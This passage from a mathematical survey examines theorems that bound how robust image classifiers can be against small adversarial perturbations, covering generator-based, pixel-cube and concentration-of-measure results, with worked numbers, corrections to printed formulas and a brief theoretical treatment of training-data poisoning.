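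Fawzi and colleagues trained DCGAN, an early image generator, with d = 100 on SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs, and CIFAR-10, a dataset of 32-by-32 colour photographs in ten classes. To estimate ω, they drew 100 latent vectors and searched the neighbourhood of each for the direction that changed the image most. They then attacked several networks. The table gives the 25th percentile of robustness across images, as a share of the average image length.

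| | Error rate | In-distribution | Unconstrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN, upper bound for any classifier | | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| LeNet, two layers | 11% | 0.033 | 0.0039 |
| ResNet-18 | 4.8% | 0.031 | 0.011 |
| ResNet-101 | 4.2% | 0.031 | 0.014 |
| CIFAR-10, upper bound for any classifier | | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| VGG | 5.5% | 0.0048 | 0.00023 |
| Wide ResNet | 3.9% | 0.0059 | 0.00020 |
| Wide ResNet, trained on adversarial examples | 16.0% | 0.0083 | 0.0020 |

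Even the adversarially trained network, among the most robust of its day, was 50 times more fragile than the CIFAR-10 bound requires, and the ordinary networks were more than 400 times more fragile. So the bound can't account for most of the observed vulnerability.

Part of the gap probably comes from the bound itself. In latent space, where smoothness plays no role, the limit was 0.016 of the typical length and the networks reached 0.0025 to 0.0066, a gap of two to seven times. For in-distribution changes to the images, the gap grows to between 11 and 21 times, because the calculation assumes that every latent step changes the image about as much as the steepest step would. Fawzi and colleagues accept that this assumption is conservative.

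### Fragile people or steep generators

The theorem also applies to people's judgements, so either small changes can fool people too, or natural images don't come from a smooth generator with many latent dimensions. At d = 100, the limits are loose enough that images could come from such a generator without small changes fooling people, but much higher dimensions could rule this out.

*Image classifiers can not be made robust to small perturbations* (2021) argues that limits for all classifiers must also hold for human vision, and gives line drawings as an example. A few thin strokes over a photograph are a small change that carries meaning for people, but nobody would call it a mistake to see the drawing.

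Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) provide better evidence on people in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*. They showed 119 online participants altered animal photographs for a fifth of a second each and asked them to choose among nine categories. Alterations computed on an ordinary network hardly affected the answers, but alterations of ℓ2 size 30 computed on an adversarially trained network moved about 90% of the answers away from the original category. When the researchers aimed for a particular category, people chose it about 60% of the time, compared with 11% by chance.

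The typical distance between two images in that collection is about 130, so a change of 30 is 23% of it. For comparison, two random latent vectors are about √(2d) apart, so with a generator that had L = 1 and roughly preserved distances, most images would have a differently labelled image within 14% of the typical distance if d = 100, and within 1.4% if d = 10,000. People are evidently easier to fool than most researchers had assumed, but the experiment doesn't show anything close to the fragility that a smooth generator with 10,000 dimensions would imply. It's also debatable whether the old label is still correct if most people now see a different animal.

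The other possibility is that the generator is steep, and the same inequality can be used in reverse to show when it must be. Because the generator g is smooth, every latent path between two classes passes through intermediate images. If the classes are large, the region around their latent boundary always has a fair amount of probability. To put almost no images in the gap between the classes, g must therefore cross the gap within a very thin layer of latent space, which makes it steep there.

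Salmona, Desolneux and colleagues (2022), in *Can Push-forward Generative Models Fit Multimodal Distributions?*, worked this out for data consisting of two equally large Gaussian clusters with standard deviation 1 and centres a distance D apart. Any Lipschitz generator that produces them exactly has

L ≥ exp(D²/8).

For D = 10 that is about 270,000. If the two clusters don't touch at all, no Lipschitz generator can produce them. In experiments on one-dimensional clusters with D = 20, a variational autoencoder, a common type of generator, filled the gap with samples. A generative adversarial network (GAN), the type DCGAN belongs to, lost parts of the clusters. A diffusion model, which starts from noise and removes it in many small steps, avoided both failures. Salmona and colleagues think this is because it applies its network many times, so the whole process can be very steep even if the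 network itself is not.

In *Intrinsic Gradient Barriers in Pushforward Deep Generative Models*, Tam, Liu and colleagues (2026) proved that well-separated clusters force large gradients in any map from a Gaussian that satisfies mild local conditions. This related result covers diffusion models run in discrete steps and doesn't assume any overall limit on steepness.

It is unsettled whether the classes of natural images are separated in this sense. Salmona and colleagues point out that generators without class labels do well on photographs of faces, which might mean that those photographs form one connected mass. If image classes are well separated, L is enormous and the 2018 bound is almost uninformative. That would not make classifiers safe, because g could be steep only between the classes and quite smooth within each one.

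### A separate generator for each class

A conditional generator, which uses a different function gᵢ for each class i, fits that arrangement. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Intrinsic Robustness of Image Distributions using Conditional Generative Models*, extended the theorem to this case. Since each class now has its own Gaussian space, they expand the classifier's errors within the class instead of expanding the other classes, and so use the error-region definition. If the classifier gets a share eᵢ of class i wrong, then

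adversarial risk ≥ Σ pᵢ·Φ(Φ⁻¹(eᵢ) + ε/Lᵢ) − δ.

Here Lᵢ limits how steep gᵢ is within a small radius of a latent vector, and δ allows for the rare vectors where that limit fails. For a classifier with 5% errors in every class and a change of size ε = Lᵢ, the bound is Φ(−1.645 + 1), or 26%. The classifier's robust accuracy, the share of images that it gets right and that have no error within ε, is then at most about 74%.

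Zhang and colleagues used two trained generators to estimate intrinsic robustness, the best robustness that any classifier with at least a given error rate could achieve. ACGAN produced handwritten digits like those of MNIST, and BigGAN produced ten classes of ImageNet photographs, which the team reduced to 32 by 32 pixels. They drew 1,000 latent vectors to estimate steepness, compared each with 2,000 random neighbours within a distance of 0.5, and took the 99.9th percentile of the steepest slopes. The estimate was 7.8 for the digit 3, for instance, and 12.4 for tabby cats.

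An unconditional GAN for MNIST had a steepness of 27, because it also has to cover the differences between digits. Zhang and colleagues report that the 2018 bound is then vacuous for changes smaller than 3. This applies only to the simplified formula, which is negative whenever ω⁻¹(ε) is below 0.67. The formula is derived from a sum over classes that is never negative. With ten equal classes, that sum still implies that a change of 3 can relabel at least 18% of images.

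For a fair comparison, Zhang and colleagues also trained classifiers on the generated images, using adversarial training and a variant called TRADES, then attacked those classifiers. The table gives the higher of the two robust accuracies in each case.

| Size of change (ℓ2) | Digits, trained | Digits, limit | Photographs, trained | Photographs, limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.8% | 98.2% | 68.5% | 83.5% |
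| 2 | 83.5% | 97.8% | 49.1% | 81.8% |
| 3 | 58.9% | 97.2% | 27.8% | 80.0% |

The limits assume an error rate of 1.5% on the digits and 15% on the photographs, close to what the trained classifiers achieved without an attack. A classifier that gets 15% of the photographs wrong can't exceed 85% accuracy even without an attack. At a change of 2, the geometry lowers that ceiling by only three percentage points, while the trained classifiers lost more than thirty. Random neighbours also tend to miss the steepest direction, so the true slopes are probably larger and the true limits higher.

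A high limit doesn't prove that a robust classifier exists, since the bound might be loose. Zhang and colleagues therefore looked for a lower bound on the best possible robustness. Correcting all of a trained classifier's mistakes on images that the generator can't produce would leave only its in-distribution errors, so its unconstrained robustness would rise to its in-distribution robustness. The best possible robustness is thus at least the in-distribution robustness of any trained classifier with the required error rate. The researchers searched the latent space for errors near each image and found that in-distribution robustness was much higher than unconstrained robustness, and for the photographs it was close to the limit.

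This supports the view that most of the vulnerability was avoidable, at least in principle. However, searching for in-distribution errors is a hard optimisation problem, and any errors the search missed would make the classifiers look more robust than they are. Correcting every mistake on inputs outside the generated images would also require knowing the right answers there, which no training method provides. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the inevitability results do not apply to real image distributions, but their evidence supports the narrower claim that concentration within the classes of these two generators does not make the failures seen in trained classifiers inevitable.

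### Diffusion models

Diffusion models have since produced far better images than the GANs of 2018, but nobody appears to have used one to repeat the estimate of intrinsic robustness. Tam and Dunson (2025), in *On the Statistical Capacity of Deep Generative Models*, proved that GANs, variational autoencoders and diffusion models with Gaussian latent vectors can produce only concentrated samples, with very few extreme values in any direction. *Gaussian Universality for Diffusion Models* (2025) also derives an approximate form of concentration for images from diffusion models.

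Neither result gives a useful number for robustness. In Tam and Dunson's theorem, the constant for a diffusion model is the product of the Lipschitz constants of its steps. If each of a thousand steps had a constant of only 1.01, the product would be about 21,000, and the resulting bound would give almost no information. A new estimate would require measuring the steepness of the whole process near typical images, as Zhang and colleagues did for GANs.

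Other researchers have used generators to find out how much robustness is achievable. *GREAT Score* (2023) averages, over generated images, the gap between a classifier's score for the correct class and its next highest score. Multiplying this average by √(π/2) gives a guaranteed lower bound on the classifier's average robustness on the generator's images.

A diffusion model can also serve as the classifier, by choosing the class for which it removes noise from the image most accurately. *Your Diffusion Model is Secretly a Certifiably Robust Classifier* (2024) reports provable accuracy of over 80% on CIFAR-10 against changes of ℓ2 size 0.25, and over 70% at 0.5. Any true limit for CIFAR-10 must be above these figures. *Robust Classification via a Single Diffusion Model* (2023) calculates that an optimal diffusion model, meaning the one that best fits the training and test images together,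 would reach 100% robust accuracy. This model is therefore tested on images it was fitted to. The paper's trained model reached 76.95% against ℓ2 changes and 35.94% against ℓ∞ changes.

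## September 2018: images in the pixel cube and the role of density

In September 2018 Shafahi and colleagues assumed that no class of images has too much of its probability in too small a volume of pixel space. This assumption about pixel values doesn't require a generator for real photographs, which nobody can write down. Their theorems cover every classifier, including one that makes no errors.

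The simplest version is for the sphere of radius 1. Each class c has its own probability density there, and V_c is the highest value of that density relative to an even spread. A class that covers the whole sphere evenly has V_c = 1, and a class that covers a tenth of it evenly has V_c = 10. Take any class whose label the classifier gives to at most half of the sphere. A random point of that class is either misclassified or within ε of a point with a different label, with probability at least

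1 − V_c·√(π/8)·exp(−(n−1)ε²/2).

(The sphere bound given earlier has n − 2 in place of n − 1, which makes no practical difference.)

The proof starts with the set of points that the classifier does *not* label c. This set covers at least half of the sphere, so by Lévy's inequality its ε-expansion covers nearly all of it. The remaining points are exactly the safe ones, which are labelled c and have only points labelled c within ε. The density of class c is at most V_c times the uniform density everywhere, so the probability that a random point from class c is safe is at most V_c times the fraction of the sphere that the safe points cover.

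With n = 3,072 and ε = 0.05, the safe points cover at most 1.35% of the sphere. If V_c = 10, at least 86% of the class is vulnerable. If V_c = 100, the bound is negative and therefore vacuous, but doubling ε to 0.1 raises it to over 99.99%.

### From Gaussian space to the cube

An image with n values between 0 and 1 is a point in the cube [0,1]ⁿ. The sphere proof relies on knowing which sets expand least, and for the cube the answer depends on both the volume of the set and ε. Even which sets have the smallest boundary is only partly known. Milman (2024), in *Isoperimetric Inequalities on Slabs with applications to Cubes and Gaussian Slabs*, describes the conjecture for three dimensions. The conjectured best shape is a piece of a ball in a corner for volumes up to about 16%, a quarter-cylinder along an edge up to about 32%, and a flat slice from there to one half. Mathematicians have proved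 this only for some volumes, and Milman shows that the corresponding conjecture is false in ten or more dimensions.

Shafahi and colleagues avoid the problem by using the Gaussian inequality. They take n independent standard normal coordinates and apply Φ to each. The chance that Φ(z) is at most t equals the chance that z is at most Φ⁻¹(t), which is t. So each new coordinate is uniform between 0 and 1, and together they form a uniformly random point of the cube.

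This map also brings points closer together. The slope of Φ is the normal density, which is at most 1/√(2π), about 0.4. The difference between two points in each coordinate therefore shrinks by a factor of at least √(2π), about 2.51, and so does the ℓ2 distance between them.

Now let A be a set in the cube with volume Φ(a), and let B be the set of Gaussian vectors that the map sends into A. B has probability Φ(a). By the Gaussian inequality, expanding B by √(2π)·ε gives a set of probability at least Φ(a + √(2π)·ε), and the map sends every vector in this larger set to a point within ε of A. So

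if vol(A) = Φ(a), then vol(A_ε) ≥ Φ(a + √(2π)·ε).

If A fills at least half of the cube, its expansion leaves out at most 1 − Φ(√(2π)·ε). The standard estimate 1 − Φ(x) ≤ exp(−x²/2)/(x√(2π)), with x = √(2π)·ε, turns this into exp(−πε²)/(2πε). The rest of the proof is the same as on the sphere. Let U_c be the density ceiling, the largest value of the density of class c on the cube. If the classifier gives the label c to at most half of the cube, a random point of class c is misclassified or has an ℓ2 adversarial example within ε with probability at least

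1 − U_c·exp(−πε²)/(2πε).

The theorem as printed has 2π in the exponent instead of π. The error comes from the appendix, where the estimate for the normal tail has exp(−x²) instead of exp(−x²/2). The paper's introduction and the online summary by Shafahi and colleagues both have π, and Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues corrected the theorem in 2026.

The printed version is false. A counterexample is the cube cut in half at right angles to its main diagonal, the line from the all-black image to the all-white one. A random point's position along that line is roughly normal with standard deviation 1/√12, so the share of the cube more than ε beyond the cut is about 1 − Φ(√12·ε). For ε = 1.5 that is 1.0 × 10⁻⁷, which is above the printed formula's limit of 0.77 × 10⁻⁷.

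The corrected inequality is close to the best possible. *Dimension-free estimates on distances between subsets of volume ε* (Ismailov, Kanel-Belov and Ivlev, 2023) uses the same map to limit how far apart two sets in the cube can be. If each set fills 1% of the cube, some point in one is at most 1.86 from some point in the other, whatever the dimension. Two random points are typically 22.6 apart when n = 3,072. In high dimensions, cuts across the main diagonal produce two such sets about 1.34 apart, so the limit of 1.86 can't be improved by more than a factor of about 1.4.

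### How the density ceiling changes the bound

For U_c = 1 and ε = 1, the bound is 1 − 0.0069, so over 99% of points are misclassified or have an adversarial example within distance 1. In 3,072 dimensions, an ℓ2 change of 1 has a root-mean-square size of 1/√3,072 per value, or about 4.6 grey levels out of 255. With n = 150,528, the change is 0.7 grey levels by the same measure.

But a class with U_c = 1 fills the cube evenly, and its images look like television static. A class spread evenly over a region of volume v has U_c = 1/v, and one spread unevenly over the same region has a higher U_c. The table gives the size of change at which the bound guarantees that 99% of a class is vulnerable.

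| Density ceiling U_c | ℓ2 change for a 99% guarantee | Root-mean-square change in grey levels, n = 3,072 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 4.4 |
| 1,000 | 1.71 | 7.8 |
| 1 million | 2.24 | 10.3 |
| 10¹⁰⁰ | 8.57 | 39 |
| 2³⁰⁷², or about 10⁹²⁵ | 26.0 | 120 |

The required change grows only with the square root of the logarithm of U_c, so the theorem can give a useful guarantee even for classes that fill a tiny part of the cube. But tiny volumes arise easily in high dimensions. For the class in the last row, whose pixel values each use only half of their range, the required change is larger than the typical distance between two random points of the cube, so the guarantee is useless. At ε = 1 the bound is already vacuous once U_c exceeds 145, and U_c reaches 145 if each of the class's 3,072 pixel values avoids a strip less than half a grey level wide.

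Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues write the bound in terms of the mean square change per value, γ = ε²/n. If U_c grows as exp(λn) for some constant λ, the exponential terms combine into exp(−n(πγ − λ)). The bound then approaches certainty as n grows if γ is greater than λ/π, and becomes vacuous if γ is smaller. An attacker therefore needs a root-mean-square change of about √(λ/π) per value for a guarantee at every resolution, and higher dimensions no longer help. For a class that uses half of each value's range, λ is ln 2 and the threshold is 0.47 of the full scale. If U_c stays bounded, λ and the threshold are both zero.

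### Why the guarantee is weak for ℓ∞ changes

Many experiments limit the largest change to any single value, the ℓ∞ distance. The ℓ∞ distance between two points is never greater than their ℓ2 distance, so the same bound holds for ℓ∞ distance. But an ℓ∞ change of 1 can turn any image into any other. A useful guarantee would need ε to be a few hundredths, and the bound is vacuous at that size even for U_c = 1.

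No better proof could remove this weakness completely. Suppose a classifier looks at a single value and gives one label if it is below 0.5 and another if it is above. Expanding either half by ε raises its volume only from 0.5 to 0.5 + ε. A change of eight grey levels, or 0.031, therefore lets an attacker relabel only 6.3% of evenly spread inputs, in any number of dimensions. Milman recounts that Hadwiger, and later Barthe and Maurey, proved that no set of volume one half has a smaller boundary than this half-cube.

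More classes make the guarantee somewhat stronger, because each label covers a smaller part of the cube. With a thousand labels, at least one covers no more than a thousandth of it. If its class is spread evenly over a region of that size, U_c is 1,000 and the inequality for general volumes gives 1 − 1,000·(1 − Φ(3.09 + 2.51ε)). For the same change of eight grey levels, at least 23% of the class is vulnerable.

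Shafahi and colleagues remark that the ℓ∞ guarantee is much stronger on the sphere. This seems to be mainly an effect of scale. On a sphere of radius 1 in 3,072 dimensions, a typical coordinate has a magnitude of only 0.018, so an ℓ∞ change of 0.05, which looks small, is nearly three times as large.

### Changing only a few values

An attacker who changes few values but may change them by any amount is limited by the ℓ0 distance. The Gaussian map is no use here, so Shafahi and colleagues adapt a proof by Talagrand that adds one coordinate at a time. A point can reach the set A in two ways. It can keep its value in the new coordinate and move within the slice of A that has this value, or it can pay a cost of 1 to change that value and then move into any slice. Choosing the cheaper way at each step gives a limit on the average of exp(t × distance to A), for any positive t. Markov's inequality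 turns this limit into

vol(A_ε) ≥ 1 − exp(−ε²/n)/vol(A).

As before, A is the set of points with any label other than c, with a volume of at least one half. A random point of class c is therefore misclassified, or an attacker can relabel it by changing at most ε values, with probability at least

1 − 2U_c·exp(−ε²/n).

For U_c = 1, a 99% guarantee requires changing 128 of 3,072 values, or about 4%. At n = 150,528, it requires changing about 893 values, or 0.6%. The number grows like √n, so the share shrinks as n rises.

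Trained networks are far more fragile than this. Shamir, Safran and colleagues cite an earlier finding in *A Simple Explanation for the Existence of Adversarial Examples* (2019) that changing one pixel can alter a network's prediction on most CIFAR-10 test images. They also offer an explanation that does not depend on the volume of the classes. A ReLU network is linear within each of many small regions, and they argue that if it has m classes, changing about m input values should usually be enough to produce any chosen label. On MNIST, different changes to the same 11 pixels made a network that had confidently recognised a digit label it as any other digit. Unlike the cube theorem, their argument allows values outside the permitted range.

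### When at least one adversarial example must exist

A weaker conclusion needs a weaker assumption. Suppose the classifier gives the label c to less than half of the cube, and consider the support of class c, meaning the region where its density is above zero. If the ε-expansion of the support fills more than half of the cube, it must include a point with another label, and that point is within ε of an input that class c can produce. By the cube inequality, this happens whenever the support has a volume greater than

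½·exp(−πε²).

For ε = 1 the threshold is 2.2% of the cube. For ε = 10, the size of change that Shafahi and colleagues used to illustrate adversarial photographs, it is about 2 × 10⁻¹³⁷. Even this tiny volume is a substantial requirement in 3,072 dimensions, because a smaller cube with that volume has sides of length 0.90. A class that uses only half of each value's range therefore doesn't meet the condition. For changes to at most 100 of the 3,072 values, the ℓ0 version of the condition requires a support of about 5% of the cube.

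Shafahi and colleagues also consider the largest possible ℓ2 change, ε = √n, and find that the condition holds if the support contains a cube with sides of only 0.043. They rightly warn that this doesn't imply that a *small* adversarial example exists, because a change of √n can turn the all-black image into the all-white one.

### Whether the nearby point is really an error

These theorems use the corrupted-instance definition of an adversarial example, so none of them requires the classifier to make a mistake. Mahloujifar and colleagues note that this definition does not always guarantee that the classifier is wrong about the altered input.

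Suppose class 1 fills the half of the cube where the first value is below 0.5, and class 2 fills the other half. The one-value classifier, which checks only the first value, is then always right. Both classes have U_c = 2, so the theorem correctly implies that at least 98.6% of each class has a differently labelled point within a distance of 1. But the label at that point is correct, as with the two hemispheres earlier.

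A change of a few grey levels probably doesn't alter what a photograph shows, but this robustness counts against the theorem's assumption. The bound also applies to people, at least if we imagine a person labelling every point of the cube. If that person would still recognise at least half of all cat pictures after any change of ℓ2 size 2, or about nine grey levels at n = 3,072, the density ceiling for cat pictures would have to be at least 1.8 million. If the same is true for changes of size 5, the ceiling must be at least 2 × 10³⁵. The more robust people are, the further the classes must be from the evenly spread ones for which the theorem implies widespread adversarial examples.

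Shamir and colleagues describe the same weakness in terms of the classifier. Most of the cube consists of images that look like static, and a network must label all of them. The natural pictures of a class may be a tiny fraction of the region with that label and may all lie deep inside it. By the theorem, most of the region's volume would still be close to its boundary, but that would not imply anything about the pictures.

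Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, constructed an example on the sphere. One class lies within a distance of 0.1 of a fixed point P, and its density rises without limit towards P, so that the distance of its points from P is uniform between 0 and 0.1. The other class is spread evenly over the rest of the sphere. A single flat cut separates the classes, and a change of 0.01 can move only about a tenth of the first class across it. In high dimensions, almost none of the second class lies near the cut. The sphere theorem is vacuous here because V_c is infinite. Pal and colleagues don't dispute the theorem, but they say it gives useful guarantees only for sufficiently flat distributions.

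### The escape routes and the replies to them

Shafahi and colleagues acknowledge that neighbouring pixels in simple images are strongly correlated, which confines a class to a small part of the cube and makes U_c large. They treat U_c as an inverse measure of complexity, and suggest that varied classes of photographs have a much lower U_c than handwritten digits and may be more vulnerable for that reason. But even a lower U_c can be far too high for the bound to be useful. When Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues put their measurements of image classes into the formula, the result was below zero.

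In the extreme case, the data lie on a surface with fewer than n dimensions, which has no volume, so U_c is infinite. Shafahi and colleagues reply that one can give the data a positive volume by adding a little uniform noise to every pixel, then look for adversarial examples of the noisy images. They say this works "at least in theory", but small noise leaves the density very high. Noise of up to eight grey levels in either direction spreads a single image over a cube with sides of 0.063, so its density is about 16ⁿ. The ceiling on density for a surface with far fewer than n dimensions is not much lower. By the formula for exponential growth, the bound would then require a root-mean-square change of up to 0.94 of the full scale.

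A classifier could also answer "don't know" for most of the cube and keep its class labels for small regions around real images, which could make it hard for an attacker to produce a wrong class. Shafahi and colleagues reply that the attacker could still easily push images into the "don't know" region. This follows from the theorem if U_c is moderate, since "don't know" counts as another label. Such an attack does less harm to a system that can pass a doubtful image to a person than to one that must act at once.

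Reducing the number of input dimensions might also help, for instance by compressing the image or passing it through an autoencoder, a network that encodes an image in fewer numbers and then rebuilds it. Averaging each block of two by two pixels reduces the ℓ2 size of any change to at most half. If U_c stayed the same, an attacker would need a change to the original image at least twice as large to get the same guarantee. Shafahi and colleagues think it reasonable to assume that U_c would not rise much, but less safe to assume that the classifier would stay accurate. Attackers had already broken the autoencoder defence they cite, as they note in their review of earlier defences.

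The last possibility is that adversarial examples exist but are too hard to compute, perhaps because the classifier's output is flat around most images, so the attacker has no gradient to follow. Shafahi and colleagues accept that this could prevent attacks in practice.

They conclude that the question in their title is ill-posed. Every classification problem has some limit on robustness, which depends on the data, the attacker's strength and how changes are measured. They add that nobody can know the exact properties of real image distributions, but that the limits for complex classes may be "far worse than our intuition tells us". Their evidence comes from attacks on trained networks, including some on artificially enlarged digits, and they don't estimate U_c for any real dataset. Zhang and colleagues complained in 2020 that no theoretical paper of this kind had tested its assumptions on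 real images.

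## Late 2018: the general theorem for concentrated spaces

The theorems for the sphere, the smooth generator and the cube each rely on an isoperimetric inequality for one space. In late 2018 Mahloujifar and colleagues extended the argument to any data distribution and measure of distance for which the concentration function α(ε) is small for small ε. This function is the most probability that can lie more than ε from a set holding at least half of the probability. Under these conditions, any classifier with a constant error rate, such as 1%, has an adversarial risk close to 1 under the error-region definition.

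This widens the range of the result considerably, because mathematicians can often bound α for spaces where nobody knows which sets expand least.

### Expanding the error region twice

The concentration function applies only to sets with probability at least one half, and an error region E usually has far less. Mahloujifar and colleagues therefore expand E in two steps.

If ε₁ is large enough that α(ε₁) is below the error rate μ(E), then expanding E by ε₁ gives a set with more than half of the probability. Otherwise, the safe points, those more than ε₁ from any error, would hold at least half of the probability. Expanding this safe set by ε₁ would leave out at most α(ε₁), which is less than μ(E), so the expanded set would overlap E. Some safe point would then be within ε₁ of an error, which contradicts the definition of a safe point.

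The expanded error region now holds more than half of the probability, so the definition of α applies to it directly. Expanding it by a further ε₂ leaves out at most α(ε₂). So

if μ(E) > α(ε₁), then the adversarial risk at distance ε₁ + ε₂ is at least 1 − α(ε₂).

For a standard Gaussian, this general argument gives the same distance as the exact Gaussian calculation. There α(ε) is exactly 1 − Φ(ε), so for a 1% error rate and a 99% risk, each step adds 2.33 and the total is 4.65. For most spaces, mathematicians know only an upper bound on α, which gives longer distances. With the simple bound α(ε) ≤ ½·exp(−ε²/2), the Gaussian total would be 5.59.

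### Lévy families

A Lévy family is a sequence of spaces, one for each dimension n, in which α(ε) tends to zero for every fixed ε as n grows. In a *normal* Lévy family it does so at a Gaussian rate:

α(ε) ≤ k₁·exp(−k₂ε²n),

where k₁ and k₂ are constants that don't depend on n. Mahloujifar and colleagues list these examples, most of them with distances scaled so that typical points stay about the same distance apart in every dimension.

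| Space | How one draws a random point | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Sphere of radius 1 | Evenly over the surface | Straight line or along the surface |
| Gaussian space | n independent normal coordinates | Euclidean |
| Cube, solid ball | Evenly over the volume | Euclidean |
| Product space | n independent coordinates, with any distributions | Share of coordinates that differ |
| Rotations of n-dimensional space | Evenly over all rotations | Euclidean, between the matrices |
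| Orderings of n items | All orderings equally likely | Share of positions that differ |

Putting the Gaussian rate into the two-step argument shows that an adversarial risk of 1 − γ needs a distance of at most about

(√ln(k₁/μ(E)) + √ln(k₁/γ)) / √(k₂n).

The printed theorem takes a single square root of the sum of the two logarithms, which gives a smaller distance than the proof supports. The Gaussian half-space is a counterexample. For a 1% error rate and a 99% risk, the printed formula gives 3.96 standard deviations, but expanding a half-space of probability 1% by that distance covers only 94.8% of the space. The correct distance is at most √2 times the printed one, so the dependence on n is unaffected.

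The bound depends on the error rate only through its logarithm. The distance therefore still shrinks to zero as n grows, even if the error rate also falls, as long as it falls more slowly than exponentially in n.

Mahloujifar and colleagues remark that natural spaces seem more likely to be Lévy families than not. That may be true of the spaces mathematicians study, where points are usually spread evenly or have independent coordinates, but photographs have neither property. They leave open whether images concentrate and suggest studying the question. Later researchers did so by measuring real datasets.

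### Changing a few independent coordinates

The product spaces in the table were the most useful new case. The coordinates must be independent, but they can have different distributions and don't even have to be numbers. Talagrand's inequality for the number of changed coordinates, which Shafahi and colleagues had adapted for the cube, holds for all such spaces:

μ(A_ε) ≥ 1 − exp(−ε²/n)/μ(A).

Let A be the error region of a classifier with a 1% error rate. For the theorem to guarantee that at most 1% of inputs lie farther than ε from A, exp(−ε²/n) must be at most 1/10,000, so ε must be about √(9.21n). For n = 3,072, that is 168 coordinates, or 5.5% of them. For n = 150,528, it is about 1,178, or 0.8%. Reducing the error rate to one in a million raises the distance for n = 3,072 only from 168 to 238.

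Diochnos and colleagues had already treated the special case of n random bits, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. In this case, the sets that expand least are Hamming balls, such as the set of all strings with at least a certain number of ones. The number of ones in a random string is roughly normal with a standard deviation of √n/2, so a ball that holds 1% of the strings begins 2.33 standard deviations from the mean. Flipping about 1.16√n bits is therefore enough to reach an error from half of all strings. For n = 3,072, that is 64 or 65 bits, and 129 bits are enough for 99% of strings. The general inequality gives 168 bits for 99% of strings, about 30% more.

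The result can fail when the bits are not independent. Suppose that all n bits are always equal, so that half of the strings are all zeros and half are all ones. A classifier that is wrong only on the all-ones string has an error rate of 50%, yet an attacker who starts from the all-zeros string must flip every bit to cause an error. *Classifying the Concentration of the Boolean Cube for Dependent Distributions* (2024) studies a simpler form of concentration, the spread of distances from a fixed point, and notes that it fails when the distribution "separates mass" in this way. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph are strongly dependent, so the figure of 168 does not apply to photographs.

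### Poisoning: the training set as a point in a product space

In a poisoning attack, the attacker alters the training data instead of the input. Mahloujifar and colleagues noticed that the same inequality applies, under the more believable assumption that training examples are drawn independently. A training set of m examples is then a point in a product space with m coordinates. Each coordinate is a whole labelled example, and its pixels can depend on each other in any way.

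Take a deterministic learning algorithm and any outcome that the defender wants to avoid, for instance that the trained classifier misreads one particular stop sign. Let δ be the probability of this outcome with an untouched random training set. The training sets that lead to it form a set of probability δ, so all but a share γ of training sets are within

√(m·ln(1/(δγ)))

replacements of one that does. The attacker swaps in those examples, all of them correctly labelled.

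With 60,000 examples and δ = γ = 1%, the attacker needs at most 743 replacements, or 1.2% of the data, to raise the probability of the bad outcome from 1% to 99%. If only the average number of replacements is limited, an average of about 372 is enough to make the outcome certain. Earlier attacks of this kind, which altered a random share p of the examples, could raise the error only by an amount proportional to p.

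The theorem implies less about a classifier's overall accuracy. A good learner may almost never produce a classifier with, say, 20% errors, so δ for that outcome could be too small for the bound to be useful. The theorem therefore doesn't contradict the successful defences against poisoning, which limit the overall error. The proof assumes the attacker sees the whole training set in advance, and it gives no efficient way to choose the replacements.

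### Dohmatob's theorem: concentration within each class

Dohmatob (2018), in *Limitations of Adversarial Robustness*, published the next year as *Generalized No Free Lunch Theorem for Adversarial Robustness*, applied the idea to each class separately. The classes can be as far apart as one likes, provided that the distribution P of each class satisfies Talagrand's transportation-cost inequality. This inequality relates two ways of comparing P with any other distribution Q. The transport distance W(Q, P) is the root-mean-square distance one must move the probability to turn P into Q, using the cheapest plan. The relative entropy KL(Q‖P) is the average, over points drawn from Q, of the logarithm of the ratio between the two densities. The inequality holds with noise level σ if, for every Q,

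W(Q, P) ≤ σ·√(2·KL(Q‖P)).

A short proof leads from here to adversarial examples. Let e be the classifier's error rate on class k, and let B be the set of inputs that it labels as something other than k. Restricting P to B gives a distribution with relative entropy ln(1/e). Let s be the share of the class that is more than ε from B. Restricting P to those points gives relative entropy ln(1/s). The two restricted distributions are at least ε apart, and the triangle inequality through P gives

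ε ≤ σ√(2·ln(1/e)) + σ√(2·ln(1/s)).

Write ε* for the first term on the right. Solving for s shows that for any ε above ε*, the share of the class that withstands the attack is at most

exp(−(ε − ε*)²/(2σ²)).

For a 1% error rate, ε* is 3.03σ, and at twice that distance, 6.07σ, at most 1% of the class is still safe. For a Gaussian class, the exact distance is 4.65σ. Dohmatob's abstract describes the required change as slightly greater than the natural noise level, which understates a factor of between three and six.

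The inequality holds for a Gaussian class if σ is at least the standard deviation in the direction of greatest variance. More generally, it holds for densities of the form exp(−v) when v curves upwards by at least 1/σ² in every direction. These densities are log-concave, with a single peak that falls away at least as fast as a Gaussian. The inequality also holds for points spread evenly over a closed surface with positive Ricci curvature, and σ is smaller when the curvature is greater. On the sphere of radius 1 in 500 dimensions, with a 1% error rate, the theorem gives an upper bound of about 0.19 on the mean distance to an error, while the isoperimetric inequality gives 0.104. A map with Lipschitz constant L multiplies σ by at most L, so the inequality also holds for images from a smooth generator and for points spread evenly through a cube.

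"Fooled" here means that the classifier gives an input from class k a different label. The theorem requires the classifier to make some errors on the class. For a perfect classifier, ε* is infinite and there is no bound, so the theorem, unlike the cube theorem, is compatible with people's stable labels. But it does not guarantee that k is still the only reasonable label after the input is changed. If two Gaussian classes overlap, the nearest "error" may be a point that more plausibly belongs to the other class.

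The noise level can also be too large for the bound to be useful. Suppose the photographs in a class differ in overall brightness, with all 3,072 values rising or falling together by a standard deviation of 0.1. The class then has a standard deviation of 0.1 × √3,072, or 5.5, along that direction, so σ must be at least 5.5. With σ that large, the guarantee covers 99% of the class only if changes of about 34 are allowed, and the distance from an all-black image to an all-white one is only 55.

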